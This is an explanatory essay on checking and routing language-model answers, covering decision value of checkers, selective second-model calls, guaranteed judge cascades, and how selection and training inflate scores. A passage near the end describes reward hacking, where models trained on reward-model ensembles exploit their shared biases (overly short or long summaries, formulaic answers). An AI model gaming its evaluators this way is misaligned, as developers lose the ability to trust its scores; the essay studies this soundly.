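A further opinion has value only if it could change the decision. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones triples the odds that an answer is right when it accepts, and divides them by seven when it rejects. An answer with 80% confidence would go to the reviewer without the check, and acceptance raises its confidence only to 92%, which is still too low to skip the reviewer. At 99.5%, even a rejection leaves confidence at 96.6%, so the user accepts the answer either way. With these costs, this checker can change the decision only for answers that start between about 86% and 99% confidence.

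The table shows the average cost per answer, before paying for the check itself.

| Confidence before the check | Cost without the check | Cost with the check | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 5.00 | 3.80 | 1.20 |
| 95% | 5.00 | 2.15 | 2.85 |
| 97% | 3.00 | 1.49 | 1.51 |
| 99% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 99.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If the check costs 0.50, it is worth running at 90%, 95% and 97% confidence, but not at 99%. The saving also depends on whether the checker misses the same errors as the first score. If it accepts 60% of those wrong answers instead of 30%, the saving at 95% confidence falls from 2.85 to 1.43.

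A system can have a second model answer the question itself instead of checking the first model's answer. This helps only if the second model is more likely to be right, and low confidence in the first model's answer doesn't establish that. Chen tested whether software could predict which of 15 models to use for each question. The best single model got 92.3% of a mixed set of questions right, and perfect selection would have raised that to 96.7%. Four prediction methods achieved almost none of this gain. One of them asked GPT-5-mini to choose, and it picked the same model every time. Chen's explanation is that when strong models disagree, the question's text gives little indication of which one will be right.

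### Which answers to send to a second model

Xue and colleagues save money by consulting the second model only when the answering model's self-consistency is neither high nor low. Their system measures the average distance among the answering model's samples. It treats the answer as true if that distance is below a lower threshold and as false if it is above an upper threshold. Between the two thresholds, the system calls the second model and judges the answer by the distance between the two models' answers.

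The table shows what share of questions had to go to the second model, Llama-3-70B, to keep most of the largest possible gain in AUROC over self-consistency.

| Question set | To keep 70% of the gain | To keep 90% | To keep 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 48.5% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 43.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 39.5% | 65.0% | 72.0% |

Keeping 95% of the gain therefore saved 13.5% to 28% of the second model's computation. The remaining computation can still be large. If the answering model has 7 billion parameters and the second has 70 billion, checking every question adds ten times the original computation, and checking 72% of them adds about seven times. Accepting 70% of the gain saves more than half the calls. When the second model was weaker than the answering model, consulting it too often made the results worse, so an intermediate number of calls worked best.

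The rule leaves the most consistent answers unchecked, but Hamidieh and colleagues found that other models help most with those answers. For example, Llama's answers about who sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)" were mostly wrong, but their average distance was only 0.18. With a lower threshold of 0.2, the rule would have accepted the error without consulting Mixtral.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Xue and colleagues used short factual questions and one second model at a time, often a much larger one. Hamidieh and colleagues used several models of similar size and pooled ten kinds of tasks, including translation and summaries, so some of the pattern may come from differences between tasks rather than between right and wrong answers to the same task. Xue and colleagues also counted every call to the second model as extra computation, while Hamidieh and colleagues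 gave both methods the same number of samples, so skipping the other models would not have reduced the total.

Both findings could also be true at once, because they measure different things. Suppose 500 questions get very consistent answers, 25 of which are wrong, and 300 get moderately consistent answers, 120 of which are wrong. If the second model exposes 60% of the errors in the first group and 40% in the second, it catches a larger share of the errors among the very consistent answers. But it finds only 15 errors in 500 checks there, compared with 48 in 300 checks in the other group.

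The best group to check then depends on the cost of an error. If the referral threshold is 95%, a middling answer with 60% confidence goes to a person whatever the checker decides, because acceptance raises confidence only to 82%. The check saves most on a consistent answer with 95% confidence. If an uncaught error costs 10 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 50% and the check saves more on the middling answer. A rejection lowers that answer to 18%, but leaves the consistent one at 73%, still above the threshold. Skipping the check on the most consistent answers therefore makes more sense when errors cost less.

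A fair comparison would use the same models and questions for both approaches. Researchers could store ten answers from each model to every question, then apply different checking rules to the stored answers, using the same total computation for each rule. The rules could check answers with middling consistency, the most consistent answers, a random selection, or every answer with fewer samples. For each task, researchers would set the thresholds on half of the questions and test them on the other half. They should also compare the total cost of reviews and uncaught errors for several assumed costs per error, since AUROC weights all mistakes equally.

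### A cascade with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a cascade, which starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one only when necessary. The models judge which of two responses most people would prefer. Mistral-7B judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, GPT-3.5 judges instead, and if that model's confidence is also too low, GPT-4 does. If GPT-4's confidence is too low as well, the system abstains.

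One method estimates a judge's confidence by prompting it five times, each time with five examples of how people judged other pairs of responses. The confidence score is the average probability that the judge gives to its preferred response. On one set of chatbot responses, GPT-4's ordinary probabilities had an ECE of 0.217 and an AUROC of 0.642. This method lowered the ECE to 0.095 and raised the AUROC to 0.723.

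The guarantee comes from how the software chooses its thresholds, using about 500 examples that people have already judged. Suppose the user wants verdicts to match human preferences at least 90% of the time. The software starts with a very strict threshold and counts how many of the verdicts that pass disagree with the human judgments. It then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for sampling error. It loosens the threshold in small steps as long as this limit is at most 10%, and keeps the last threshold before the first failure.

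For example, if 12 out of 200 accepted verdicts differ from people's, the observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 9%, so the threshold passes. With 20 disagreements, the observed rate is exactly 10%, but the limit is about 13%, so it fails. These limits allow a 10% chance of error, so the accepted verdicts are guaranteed to meet the target for at least 90% of the calibration samples one might draw.

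Jung and colleagues tested this on real chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement, splitting the data at random 1,000 times. The cascade met the target in 91% of the splits and gave a verdict on 63% of the pairs. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those verdicts. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 85% gave a verdict on 95% of the pairs but met the target in only 0.1% of the splits. Setting GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement rate, without the safety margin, met the target in 54% of the splits.

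The cascade isn't always cheap. At this target, with five prompts per judge, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one prompt per judge, it cost 66% as much and still covered 61% of the pairs. At a lower target of 80%, a cascade without GPT-4 covered 68% of the pairs at 13% of the cost. GPT-4 alone agreed with people 78% of the time when it judged every pair.

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. Jung and colleagues tested what happens when the responses in the two sets come from different chatbots. The cascade still met its targets more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. But the conversations in both sets came from the same source, so the result may not apply to a system that moves from everyday chat to legal questions. *SCOPE* (2026), a later method for judging pairs, makes the same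 kind of assumption. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work showing that such guarantees fail when the data change, unless someone verifies them again.

The guarantee also holds only on average across accepted verdicts, so the error rate on a rare topic could be much higher. It covers only agreement with people, who may be wrong. For factual questions, one could use the same procedure with examples labelled right or wrong.

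The search for a threshold works well only if more confident verdicts are more often right, and this relationship can weaken when a model chooses among many responses. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of thresholds for Qwen2.5-72B on summaries. The stricter threshold gave lower agreement with people in 14% of the comparisons with five candidates and 34% of those with 20. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, this would happen in about half of the comparisons.

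In their solution, the judge first makes a shortlist, then chooses from it only when one response is clearly ahead. If the shortlist contains the best response 90% of the time and the choice from it is right 90% of the time, the combined guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. This guarantee also assumes that the shortlist is at least as reliable for the cases the system accepts as for the rest.

A guarantee doesn't make a cascade more accurate than its best member. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cascades scored below the best single judge on seven of nine test sets, though they often cost much less.

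### How selection uses up the evidence

A score calibrated on ordinary answers can become too high once a system uses it to select answers. Suppose the system keeps asking for new answers until the checker accepts one. Suppose also that 62.5% of the questions are easy, and that the model gets 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones right, so its overall accuracy is 60%. The checker again accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

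| Attempt on which the checker accepts | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| First | 82% |
| Second | 60% |
| Third | 39% |
| Fourth | 29% |

The checker is equally strict each time, but most easy questions drop out after the first attempt, so the remaining ones are mostly hard. Wrong answers to hard questions get many chances to pass, so a confidence score of 82% for every accepted answer would be far too high for those accepted on later attempts. If the system kept trying until it had an accepted answer to every question, 70% of its answers would be right.

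Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed a set of automatic tests, then used a larger, hidden set to find which of those were wrong. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Weaker models also produced more programs that passed the first tests but failed the hidden ones. As a result, some weak models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, however many attempts they had.

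Stroebl and colleagues then counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each accepted wrong one as a loss of 4. Even ignoring the cost of computation, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown. When the loss for each accepted wrong program was large enough, the best number was zero.

Using several checkers helps only with the errors they don't share. When a system generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score, it favours candidates whose scores are too high. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive an upper limit on how far the winner's score exceeds its true quality, on average:

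Overstatement ≤ √(2 × v × ln K)

Here K is the number of candidates and v is the variance of the error in the average score. The formula leaves out any error that raises every candidate's score equally, and it assumes that very large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution.

Suppose each checker's error has a standard deviation of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. With five checkers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit rises from 0.09 for two candidates to 0.20 for 32. For 32 candidates, adding more checkers like these can't lower the limit below 0.19, but using five independent checkers would lower it to 0.12.

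Afrin and Shihab also tested five real judges on 120 math word problems, with 32 answers to each problem from a very small model. At least one answer was right for about 37% of the problems, but the answer with the highest average score was right for only 10%. That was 2.8 percentage points better than relying on a single judge did on average. None of the more complex ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average at choosing right answers. The small model solved so few problems that these results may not apply to stronger models.

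Training can amplify shared errors further, because the model learns to produce more of whatever the checkers score highly. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether groups of five reward models would prevent a language model from exploiting their mistakes. The groups did better than single reward models, especially when each member had its own initial training on general text. Members that shared that training tended to overrate the same responses.

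But even the more varied groups had shared weaknesses. Language models trained to write factual summaries made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers. All the reward models in a group could give such responses high scores, so their agreement no longer indicated quality. The models were small by today's standards, but the cause of the failure doesn't depend on size. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when reward models share a bias, training on their average steers the language model towards that bias.

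After selection or training, one therefore has to measure the score's accuracy again on the remaining answers. Another language model that wasn't involved in the selection or training may not do this reliably. Afrin and Shihab compared two such models from different families and found that their scores had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended requests. Answers labelled by people or checked by exact calculation are better evidence.

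### Products that consult several models

Some commercial products now consult several models as a standard feature. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council in February 2026. According to Thomson Reuters, it sends each question to Claude, GPT and Gemini, and a fourth model combines their answers into one.

Microsoft followed with two features in Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes research reports. In Critique, Claude reviews a draft written by GPT. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (March 30, 2026) reports that Critique is the default when users let Researcher choose the model. The other feature, also called Model Council, gives the same question to a GPT agent and a Claude agent, keeps both reports and adds a summary, according to Microsoft. Users need to belong to the company's early-access program.

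Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* cites DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks, on which Researcher with Critique, where a second model reviews the report, scored higher than every other system evaluated. Users can't learn from this overall score how often two models are wrong when they agree, which they need to know to apply the referral rule. They can measure this by checking a random sample of the claims on which the models agree. To be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of such claims are wrong, they would have to check 59 and find no errors.
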